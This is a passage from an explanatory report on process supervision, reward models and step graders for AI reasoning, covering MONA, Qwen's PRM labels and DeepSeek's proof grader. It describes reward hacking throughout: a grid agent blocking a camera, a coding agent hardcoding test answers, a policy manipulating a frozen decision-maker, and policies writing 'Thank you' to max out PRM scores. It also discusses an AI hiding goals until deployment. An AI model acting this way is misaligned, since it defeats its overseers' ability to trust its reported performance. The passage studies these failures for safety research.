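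The coding result cannot show how much performance the method gives up, because the researchers chose a task on which ordinary training would lead to reward hacking. When a reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen this way, the researchers replied that they wanted them too. They had tried more realistic settings but found it hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models, and most of the team had since moved on.

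As a compromise, developers could train an agent to look a few steps ahead. In the grid game, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent push a box into a hole while a camera watched. The episode was supposed to end after one box, but an agent that blocked the camera could score with two. Agents that looked only a short way ahead often failed when the approval was noisy, and those that looked far ahead blocked the camera. Agents in between did the task as intended. When the hack took more boxes, and therefore more steps, agents could look further ahead without blocking the camera. A developer who does not know what the hack is cannot calculate this limit.

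### What remains unsolved

The coding task also allowed a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. The model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers penalized long programs enough that this did not increase the model's reward. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch and usually do less damage, if developers keep each step small enough to evaluate.

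MONA also doesn't guarantee against longer hacks, because actions that each look best on their own may happen to set one up, or the model may pursue a goal it acquired in some other way. The evidence for MONA comes from two-step language tasks and a toy game. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an environment in which agents bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never settled into it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

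*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the one extension from 2026, covers only the grid game. Heath used DeepMind's released data to confirm the original result that agents hacked 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to predict intended and hacked behavior. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for MONA with perfect approval, and an agent that usually fails has few opportunities to hack. Most settings were run only once, for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Training a classifier on hacked behavior also requires someone to recognize the hack, which MONA was meant to make unnecessary. Heath left approval from rollouts to future work, so the evidence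 against it still comes mainly from the loan experiment.

### Byrnes and Karnofsky on what makes it safe

Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision does not limit hidden thinking. An AI could think for five hours in a way nobody could read and then propose an email. This would still count as process-based if the AI had no contact with people or the internet while thinking, an auditor judged the email before anyone sent it, and the resulting training signal affected only those five hours of thinking. Shah later confirmed in the discussion of the MONA blog post that this is the same idea as MONA.

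Byrnes and Karnofsky agree that this prevents the gradual reinforcement of power-seeking, but they disagree about how much danger remains. Byrnes argues that five hours of productive thinking requires planning, creativity and a good model of the auditor. An AI with those abilities might also come to care about what happens after the audit, because predicting the future accurately helps it predict what the auditor will like. It could behave well throughout training and then act on that concern for later outcomes in an unfamiliar situation.

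Karnofsky replied that this was noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes, and he thought there was a significant chance it would not happen at all. DeepMind's experiments support the part the two agree on by showing that training stops encouraging certain hacks when it stops rewarding them. The experiments were not designed to reveal goals that a model acquires without being rewarded for them.

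### How far the result carries over to mathematics

By Karnofsky's standard, solving an ordinary math problem involves only thinking. No step affects the world, so even outcome supervision gives the model no opportunity to tamper, and the choice between rollout and judge labels matters little for the part of the incentives claim about tampering.

Hacks do not need real-world effects, however. The loan summary also changed only the text that a model read next. The hack appeared because the later reward favored something the developers did not want, and an early step could help bring it about. In mathematics, the later reward is for a right answer, which developers do want, but they may not want the route the model takes to it. In the pen problem, a model could begin by writing "The total is probably 7" without calculating anything. If a completer adopted the guess, it would reach the right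 answer, and the rollout label would be high. A judge asked whether the line follows from the problem could reject it.

The loan result applies more directly when the check can be wrong or open to influence, as with the coding agent that could edit its tests or an assistant graded by its users.

Rollouts may help make reasoning readable. In the discussion of the blog post, a member of the MONA project described rewarding a strong model according to whether a weaker, frozen model could finish the task from its reasoning. The strong model would then benefit from writing steps that the weaker one could use. The same person warned that this might let the strong model manipulate the weaker one into completing a hack, as happened with the frozen decision-maker in the loan task.

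## Qwen's comparison of rollout, judge and human labels

In DeepMind's loan experiment, approval from a language model did not encourage the hack, but the experiment did not show that a model can tell sound steps from unsound ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tested this more directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) by training PRMs on rollout, judge and human labels. The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding wrong steps, followed by the one trained on judge labels. The PRM trained on rollout labels did best when the test counted only right answers.

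### Design

Qwen's math models wrote the solutions for a dataset of 860,000 samples, which the researchers labeled in two ways. The rollout labels came from Math-Shepherd's hard-label method, with eight continuations per step. The judge labels came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that checked the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, which supplied 264,000 samples after the researchers removed overlap with the test problems. The researchers also trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd's public data, about 440,000 samples.

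The judge received the problem and the whole solution, divided into numbered paragraphs, but not the correct answer. It was prompted to check each paragraph in order, for example by recalculating, to see whether it was "logically and mathematically valid". At the first error, it had to explain what was wrong, suggest a correction and stop. The labels were therefore based mainly on the reasoning. However, the judge could see later steps while assessing earlier ones, so an implausible final answer might have influenced its verdicts.

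The first test was ProcessBench, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. To build it, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to Olympiad level and had experts locate the errors. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves every solution scores zero. The second test was best-of-8 selection on seven benchmarks, with solutions ranked by the product of their step scores.

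| Labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge and rollout labels are directly comparable because both covered the same solutions. The human labels instead covered GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems. The PRM trained on human labels did best despite having the least training data, even on Olympiad problems unlike those in its training set. Some of its advantage may come from OpenAI's practice of sending labelers convincing wrong answers, which are useful for learning to spot mistakes.

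The ranking also depended on problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, Qwen's rollout labels scored 74.0, human labels 68.2 and judge labels 60.9. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, rollout labels scored 19.8, judge labels 36.1 and human labels 44.3.

The PRMs also made different kinds of mistakes. On OlympiadBench, another hard set, the rollout PRM accepted only 41 percent of the sound solutions and located the first error in 13 percent of the flawed ones. Rollouts probably caused many of the false alarms, because a completer often fails on a hard problem even after a sound step. The judge-label PRM was mainly too lenient. It accepted 97 percent of the sound solutions and located the first error in 25 percent of the flawed ones.

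### Why the two tests disagree

Best-of-N selection scores a PRM on whether it picks solutions with correct final answers, even if their reasoning is flawed. Zhang and colleagues had people check the reasoning in correct-answer solutions from the model used in this test. They found errors in 5.1 percent of these solutions on grade-school problems, 11.9 percent on MATH, 27.4 percent on OlympiadBench and 43.4 percent on Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly rejects the flawed solutions may therefore score lower in best-of-N selection.

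ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning. Averaged over the four problem sets, the human-label PRM found the error in 38.2 percent of them, the judge-label PRM in 26.2 percent and the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts in 22.2 percent. This is the reverse of their order in best-of-8 selection. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests, finding 3.8 percent of these errors, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two trends as completely opposite. The averages are rough, since one of the four sets had just seven such solutions.

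The best-of-8 differences were small, and all four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which got 66.2 percent. Their order even depended on how the researchers combined the step scores:

| Labels | Product of scores | Lowest score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 64.3% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 65.9% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| Judge, Qwen's data | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
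| Human, PRM800K | 64.9% | 65.6% | 64.7% |

If each solution's lowest score counts, judge and human labels beat both sets of rollout labels. If only the last score counts, Qwen's rollout labels do best and slightly outperform majority voting. Zhang and colleagues explain that multiplying a rollout PRM's scores makes little sense because they are overlapping forecasts of the same final answer. They add that the last forecast already takes the whole solution into account. But after the last step, the rollout label is just the result of the answer check, so a PRM that works best when only its last score counts is working as an ORM. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from a PRM's intended purpose.

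### Evidence of drift toward outcomes

Zhang and colleagues argue that optimizing PRMs for best-of-N selection produces models that mostly score answers. As evidence, they measured how often a PRM gave its lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer. Four of the eleven PRMs they examined did this in more than 40 percent of solutions. The two highest rates, 54.6 and 52.9 percent, were for PRMs whose step scores came from outcome labels. Math-Shepherd's own PRM had a rate of 44.5 percent.

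The final-step rate does not separate the label sources well. It was only 9.8 percent for Qwen's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data and 26.8 percent for the one trained on human labels. Yet the Math-Shepherd PRM found almost none of the errors behind right answers, a tenth as many as the human-label PRM. A low final-step rate therefore doesn't show that a PRM checks the reasoning. The share of flawed solutions it catches is better evidence, and every PRM from other developers caught less than 30 percent of them.

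Qwen got better results from automatic labels than from human ones. It trained its released PRMs only on solutions where the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and caught 53.9 percent of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Automatic labels can therefore support the soundness claim at least as well as PRM800K does. Whether they also support the endorsement claim depends on how much weight a judge's approval deserves.

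### From a person's standards to a judge's label

To produce judge labels, a person decides what makes a step good and writes the criteria into a prompt. The judge applies the prompt to many solutions, and a PRM trained on the resulting labels then scores steps that neither the person nor the judge has seen. OpenAI's labelers approved particular steps, but Qwen's researchers approved instructions for judging steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes this kind of change as transferring human judgments into a reusable evaluator. This is the second of the survey's five levels, which range from people judging every case to systems that produce their own tasks and rewards. The levels describe how much work people still do and don't measure how reliable the results are.

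The person who writes a judge's prompt can leave out some of their own standards. OpenAI told its labelers to reject steps that took too long to verify, but Qwen prompted its judge to check only whether a step is valid. A valid step that almost nobody can follow would pass, so these labels do little to support the readability claim. Developers can add such a requirement, but they can't list every objection in advance. ProcessBench's annotators were given a list of four kinds of error and encouraged to use their own expertise beyond it. A person can reject a step for a reason that nobody wrote down. A judge may do so too, but the objection would then be the judge's, not the prompt writer's.

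The judge may also apply the prompt in unexpected ways. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that changing a few words in a judge's instructions could shift its F1 score by 3 to 4 points, and that some judges tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had judges grade answers against references, some of which were deliberately wrong. The judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. This may make their grades more accurate, but it means a judge doesn't always use the standard it was given.

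The PRM then learns an imperfect version of the judge's verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 when used directly on ProcessBench, while the PRM trained on its labels scored 46.5. This gap overstates the loss from training, because the direct test used a different prompt and a majority vote over eight attempts. Still, a policy gets its scores from the PRM, which can be much less accurate than the judge whose prompt a person approved.

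### How outcomes can return through the judge

Asking a judge whether steps are sound doesn't guarantee that it will base its verdict on soundness. *AURORA* (2025), for example, gives its judge the reference answer along with the solution. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, argue that this anchors a judge on the outcome, so that it approves flawed steps if the final answer is right and rejects sound ones if the answer is wrong.

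Rahman and colleagues trained one PRM on labels from a judge that had the answer key, and another on labels from the same judge without it. The PRM trained without the key scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, and the other scored 66.4. But the labels made without the key were majority votes over 16 judgments of each step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring. With a single judgment per step and no key, the score was 63.9, so the key may have improved the labels overall. The result matters more for the reach claim, because it suggests that extra computation can replace an answer key.

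A judge can also be trained on outcomes. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, RL-Tango, whose judge comments on every step and then gives a verdict on the final answer, but reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict. The developers assume that a judge has to become good at checking steps, much as DeepMind's ORM did, in order to predict whether the answer is right. RL-Tango's judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench.

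StepWiser, developed at Meta, trains its judge on rollout labels. Unlike Qwen's judge, StepWiser's receives only the problem and the reasoning so far. Its instructions are to check whether a new piece of reasoning contains "any explicit errors", and it writes an analysis before giving its verdict. But during training, it receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches a label computed from 16 continuations, and 0 otherwise.

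The prompt and the reward conflict in the pen problem. A judge that follows the prompt should reject the step that adds boxes to pens, but the rollout label for that step is positive, so the judge would get no reward for correctly rejecting it. Someone who read only the prompt and the written analysis would think the verdict assessed the reasoning, although training rewarded the judge for matching outcomes.

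StepWiser nevertheless agreed with human experts much better than expected from its labels. Its best version, with 7 billion parameters, scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, while an ordinary PRM trained on the same kind of labels scored 39.7. Both the written analysis and the reinforcement learning contributed. In a variant with slightly different labels, removing the analysis lowered the score from 60.5 to 47.9. A general-purpose Qwen model of the same size, with no special training, scored 32.6 in the original ProcessBench tests. Rewarding a judge for matching outcomes can therefore improve its ability to recognize sound reasoning, probably because the training draws on mathematical ability the model already has.

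That helps the soundness claim but not the incentives claim. As StepWiser's judge gets better at its task, its verdicts become closer to forecasts of whether the completer will succeed, so training a policy on them could bring back the hack from the loan experiment.

Few strong judges have had no outcome training. The best judge in the original ProcessBench tests was OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 87.9, compared with 61.9 for the general-purpose GPT-4o. Reasoning models like o1-mini get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A judge may learn mathematics that way and still assess a step on its merits, as a person can after years of practice with an answer key. The risk that it won't is greater when developers reward the judge for verdicts that match outcomes, as they did in RL-Tango and StepWiser.

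### Spot checks as a source of human authority

A defender of judge labels could reply that OpenAI delegated its approval too, since its researchers relied on labelers who had passed a test to review the 800,000 steps. Developers could likewise test a judge by having people check a random sample of its verdicts. If a person checks 300 verdicts and finds no mistakes, the judge's error rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. That would still allow up to 10,000 mistakes in a million labels.

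How well judges agree with people depends on the task. For *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two authors checked 100 reasoning traces that a judge had sorted by whether the model mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Cohen's kappa was 0.94 between the judge and each person and 0.96 between the two people, which is close to perfect, but the question was simple. Rahman and colleagues labeled 788 steps of math solutions by hand without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with 89 percent of the labels based on majority votes but only 76 percent of those based on single judgments.

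General-purpose judges can do much worse on harder material. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single judge asked to assess whole solutions agreed poorly with people on 80 examples. Five specialized judges, one for the answer and four for different kinds of reasoning error, did much better on the same examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's grades for answers to a Polish professional law exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

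*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding test of step labels. Experts spent more than 500 hours checking 1,860 steps that leading models of the time had written for recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which required a proof or another open-ended answer. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-5, now an older model, was the strongest judge tested and scored 86.5 percent. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had supplied Qwen's judge labels, scored 56.0 percent. Qwen's best PRM scored 37.3 at finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench.

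Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges marked nearly every step as correct. The two summary scores they report for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct imply that it accepted about 97 percent of the correct steps and caught about 15 percent of the wrong ones. Such a judge can still have a high agreement rate with experts. If 90 percent of the steps in a spot check were correct, it would agree with the experts about 89 percent of the time while missing 85 percent of the errors. A useful spot check therefore has to include many wrong steps, especially ones that lead to right answers, and report how many of them the judge catches.

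Using one judge everywhere also makes mistakes more systematic. Different labelers tend to make different mistakes, but one judge may wrongly accept the same kind of argument in every solution. Voting repeatedly with the same judge can remove only errors that vary between attempts. In StepWiser, voting over eight attempts raised the 7-billion-parameter judges' scores by only about 2 points.

Spot checks can also show where a judge is reliable. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences between chatbot answers with people's and found 68 percent agreement. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict where the two would agree and used its predictions to filter the judge's labels. Developers could filter reasoning steps in a similar way, using the judge where it usually agrees with experts and sending the rest to people. This would preserve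 more human authority than relying on a single overall agreement rate, although training could still lead a policy to write steps unlike any that people had checked.

All of this assumes that people can supply a reliable standard, which becomes harder as the problems do. *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exams, tested model judges on 50 expert-labeled examples, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.66 to 0.75. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues assigned three annotators with doctoral-level expertise to each solution and added up to two more if the three disagreed. They still discarded about 30 percent of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed less than half the time.

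The ProcessBench annotators also hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions and answers. On a task with no known answer, the people checking a judge wouldn't have that help.

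## DeepSeek's proof grader: judging reasoning when there is no answer to check

The reach claim concerns tasks that have neither a known answer nor a reference solution. Mathematical proofs are a convenient test because the problem states the conclusion, and every attempt, good or bad, ends by asserting it. A program therefore cannot tell which continuations succeeded, so rollout labels are unavailable. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs by reading them and used its grades to train a model that writes proofs. In the last two rounds of training, automatic grading replaced expert scoring entirely.

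### What the grader judges

The grader receives a problem and an entire proof, but no reference solution. It has to write an analysis explaining what is wrong with each faulty step, then score the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal error or gap. Like a judge label, this score is based on the reasoning. But the prover, the model that writes the proofs, gets a single score for the whole proof, so nine sound steps followed by a fatal one all receive the same 0.

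Grading a whole proof can catch a missing case that no individual step reveals, and it can ignore slips that don't matter. OpenAI's labelers stopped at the first error, but the experts who annotated proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) continued to the end, because models often make a minor slip before the mistake that ruins the proof. Checking each step closely still has advantages. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared four ways of grading 21 research-level proofs. The strict step-by-step checker found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones, while the other three methods repeatedly accepted invalid proofs.

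A model that learns to solve problems does not automatically learn to check proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct final answers. Its accuracy on validation problems rose from 30.0 to 47.5 percent, but it became no better at labeling proof steps on their own benchmark and got worse on four others. DeepMind's ORM did learn to check steps from answer labels, but its task was to assess solutions rather than write them.

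### From expert scores to automatic ones

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from online archives of mathematics competitions. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample. The researchers do not report the sample's size. They then trained the grader with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the grader's.

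A grader could earn this reward in full while pointing to an error that wasn't there. Suppose a solution to x² + x = 0 divides by x and so misses the root x = 0, and an expert scores it 0. A grader that also scores it 0 gets the full reward, even if it objects to the correct factoring x(x + 1) instead of the division.

To close the loophole, experts rated the grader's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults the grader reports exist and justify its score. DeepSeek then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. Because the grader was trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, some of this improvement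 may not reflect better analyses.

Next, DeepSeek trained the prover. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore gave the proof's grade a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the prover's self-assessment a weight of 0.24. The self-assessment earns the most when its score matches the grader's and the meta-verifier accepts its analysis. If the meta-verifier always gives full marks, the rewards are:

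| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover whose proof fails gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits the failure and 0 if it claims success. But the second row shows that this rewards honesty only about faults the grader detects. If the grader misses a real fault, a prover that reports it gets 0.88 instead of 1.

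As the prover improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the grader could miss in a single attempt. These were useful for training a better grader, but they needed labels. At first, experts labeled them with the help of several automatic analyses per proof. DeepSeek then automated the work:

1. The grader analyzes each proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier votes several times on whether the fault is real.
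3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the vote, the proof gets a 1.
5. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

If each analysis had an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fault, 64 analyses would all miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. Running a grader repeatedly doesn't help with faults it never recognizes.

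### How far the experts' approval carries

People wrote the grading criteria, scored the first proofs, rated the grader's analyses and helped label harder proofs in the earlier rounds. Their work supports the endorsement claim up to that point. Afterward, models trained on the experts' judgments labeled proofs that no expert had scored, and DeepSeek trained the next grader on those labels.

If the grader drifts, it will most likely become more lenient. When an analysis reports no faults, the meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept the analysis's treatment of errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. This does little harm on expert-scored proofs, because a grader that overlooks a fatal error still loses reward for giving the wrong score. But under automatic labeling, a proof whose flaw every analysis overlooks gets a 1, and training teaches the next grader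 to accept that flaw.

Shao and colleagues give direct evidence against drift in only one sentence, where they report that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgments in quality checks. They give no sample size or agreement rate. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but this result doesn't help rule out drift, because DeepSeek's own grader scored the proofs and only DeepSeek's prover had trained against such a grader.

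The competition results are better evidence because experts judged the proofs. For each problem, the final model kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs, analyzed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The experts then assessed the highest-scoring proof:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
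| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. DeepSeek's experts also graded proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports scores of 99.0 percent on the basic half and 61.9 percent on the advanced half.

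Every fully solved competition problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and when the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real errors in its proof. If the grader had drifted badly, the experts would probably have received many polished but wrong proofs. Still, this evidence comes from competition mathematics, and passing all 64 analyses is a much stricter test than a single grade.

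### Later proof graders

Missed errors are a concern because models often accept invalid proofs in more advanced mathematics. Kong and colleagues gave eleven models 888 expert-annotated proofs. On average, the models rejected 57 percent of the invalid proofs, but only 45 percent for the right reasons. The best model overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted 78 percent of the valid proofs and rejected 56 percent of the invalid ones for the right reasons. The errors GPT-5.5 missed were mostly unjustified or false inferences and incomplete arguments, although it rarely left arguments incomplete in its own proofs.

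Kong and colleagues also trained a grader, using about 2,000 expert annotations. Their meta-verifier compares each analysis with an expert's analysis of the same proof, so unlike DeepSeek's, it can penalize overlooked faults as well as invented ones. However, it only works for proofs that an expert has already analyzed. On 94 held-out proofs, rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict raised the share of invalid proofs the grader rejected from 67.3 to 72.1 percent. With more training data and a rule that all eight analyses must accept a proof, the grader rejected 85.0 percent of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4 percent of valid ones.

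Other developers have used less human labor. *ProofVerifier* (2026) combines agreement among several models with human audits to label whole proofs. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) went further and used Gemini 3 Pro to write a seven-point marking scheme for each problem. A smaller model then used these schemes to grade proofs during the training of a 4-billion-parameter prover. An experienced evaluator who read a sample of the resulting proofs found them well structured and easy to follow, which modestly supports the readability claim. The evaluator mostly agreed with the automatic grades used for testing, but judged one highly graded olympiad proof incorrect.

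Graders can also be reliable on new mathematics if they are strict enough. In *QED* (2026), a system for working on open research problems, a grader based on GPT-5.5 accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists confirmed all 17. With so few cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as 16 percent at 95 percent confidence. The result doesn't show how many good proofs the grader rejected.

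### Formal proof checking

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle avoid most of these uncertainties. A person or model writes the proof in a formal language, and the software checks whether each step follows from the definitions, earlier results and rules of logic. If every step does, the proof is valid, and no human reader or answer key is needed to confirm it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

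*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, describes several provers whose developers used a proof assistant's verdict as the reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also rewards individual steps. If the third of five steps fails, the last two also count as invalid. Checking proofs this way supports the soundness claim better than human labels can, and a bad argument cannot pass by being persuasive. But it provides no human endorsement of the reasoning and does little to make it readable, since Lean will accept a valid proof that nobody can follow.

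Ordinary reasoning rarely has the form that such software needs. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applies formal checks to logic problems in ordinary language, and requires each step to include its conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on and the rule of logic that connects them. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could not write the judgment that a trial has a low risk of bias in this form. That judgment depends on knowing how trials go wrong, and no rule of logic derives it from the trial's published report. One could add it as a premise, but the software would then check only what follows from it, not the disputed judgment itself.

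Even ordinary mathematical prose is hard to check this way. For *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence came with a matching Lean step. Lean checked the steps, and the researchers used another model to try to separate mathematical errors from failures in the Lean code. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

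A blind audit by another Claude model found that Lean's rejections were much less reliable than its approvals. When the failure had been classed as a problem with the formal code, the auditor judged 77 to 93 percent of the rejected steps sound, and the researchers removed the proofs with these failures. They kept the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error, though the auditor judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each.

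The labels were useful despite this noise. A 4-billion-parameter grader trained on them beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks, including Hard2Verify, where it scored 72.8 against 63.1. It lost on ProcessBench, 74.9 to 83.0. PRM800K contains short solutions rather than proofs, and the researchers did not train a grader on judge labels for the same proofs, so the advantage may come partly from the type of text. They suggest extending the method to other fields with software tests or scientific simulators. Those tools check results rather than arguments, so using them would make the labels outcome-based again.

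### Beyond mathematics

DeepSeek's experiment extends process supervision to problems without a checkable answer, but experts can largely agree on whether a competition proof is valid. That is not true of the forecasts and policy decisions Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind. Developers are nevertheless using model graders on open-ended tasks. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4's training used written criteria and a reward model that generates text. GLM-5's developers set criteria for creativity and expressiveness.

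Models that judge answers also often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke down experts' explanations of which of two chatbot answers was better into separate reasons, then counted how many of those reasons 19 models also gave. The best models gave only about 40 percent of them. In one case, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer as the experts, but it praised the answer's emoji and "Under 100 Characters" label instead of checking the length. It gave none of the experts' four reasons, while the larger o3 gave three.

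Training a grader only on verdicts made its reasons less like the experts' reasons. Rewarding both the verdicts and the reasons raised the match with the experts' from 25 to 37 percent. The researchers conclude that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

Automatic agreement is a weak substitute for human checking. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), people checked 500 questions about images that a model had written for its own training, and found errors in 24 percent of the majority-vote labels and 18 percent of the model judge's labels. *Counsel* (2026) provides human evaluations of both the verdicts and the criticisms that judges give when assessing agents that carry out tasks. Developers could use these evaluations to train a check like DeepSeek's on whether the faults a judge reports are real. Many existing methods lack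 such a check because they reward a judge only for its final verdict.

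## What happens when a model is trained against an automatic step score

Tests such as ProcessBench evaluate a PRM on solutions from models that weren't trained against it. During reinforcement learning against the PRM, the policy writes more of whatever scores well, including text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. A PRM that makes few mistakes on ordinary solutions can still fail as a reward, because training steers the policy toward those mistakes.

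*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three public process reward models (PRMs) and used two of them as training rewards. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM learned from solutions where rollouts and a judge agreed on the first error. The other two, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, came from Skywork, a team at Kunlun. Skywork's model card does not explain how it labeled steps, but the paper treats Skywork's score as an estimate of the chance of success, which is what rollout labels measure. Comparing these models therefore does not cleanly test rollout labels against judge labels.

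### Scores on ordinary solutions

The researchers had GPT-4o edit solutions and questions from ProcessBench. Some edits changed only the style, while others broke the link between the question and the reasoning or added a logical fault. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Edit | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
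| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Style had almost no effect on either PRM's scores. Qwen's PRM reacted sharply to two of the three faults, though it often gave a high score to a solution to the wrong question. Tiwari and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning, but that conclusion is too strong for Qwen's results here.

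The unfounded assumption shows how the two scores differ. In the published example, the edited solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before. A judge should object to the assumption, but an estimate of the chance of success probably won't fall much, because the assumption doesn't stop anyone from finishing the problem.

### Scores during training

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork's smaller PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4 percent. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to respond to every problem with a one-sentence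 statement that it would solve the problem step by step.

Cheng and colleagues used the lowest step score from Qwen's process reward model (PRM) as the reward, and saw policies learn to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday" instead of a solution. These phrases make no mathematical claims, so they contain no mistakes that would lower the score. The researchers explain that a PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a high score without taking into account that nothing follows.

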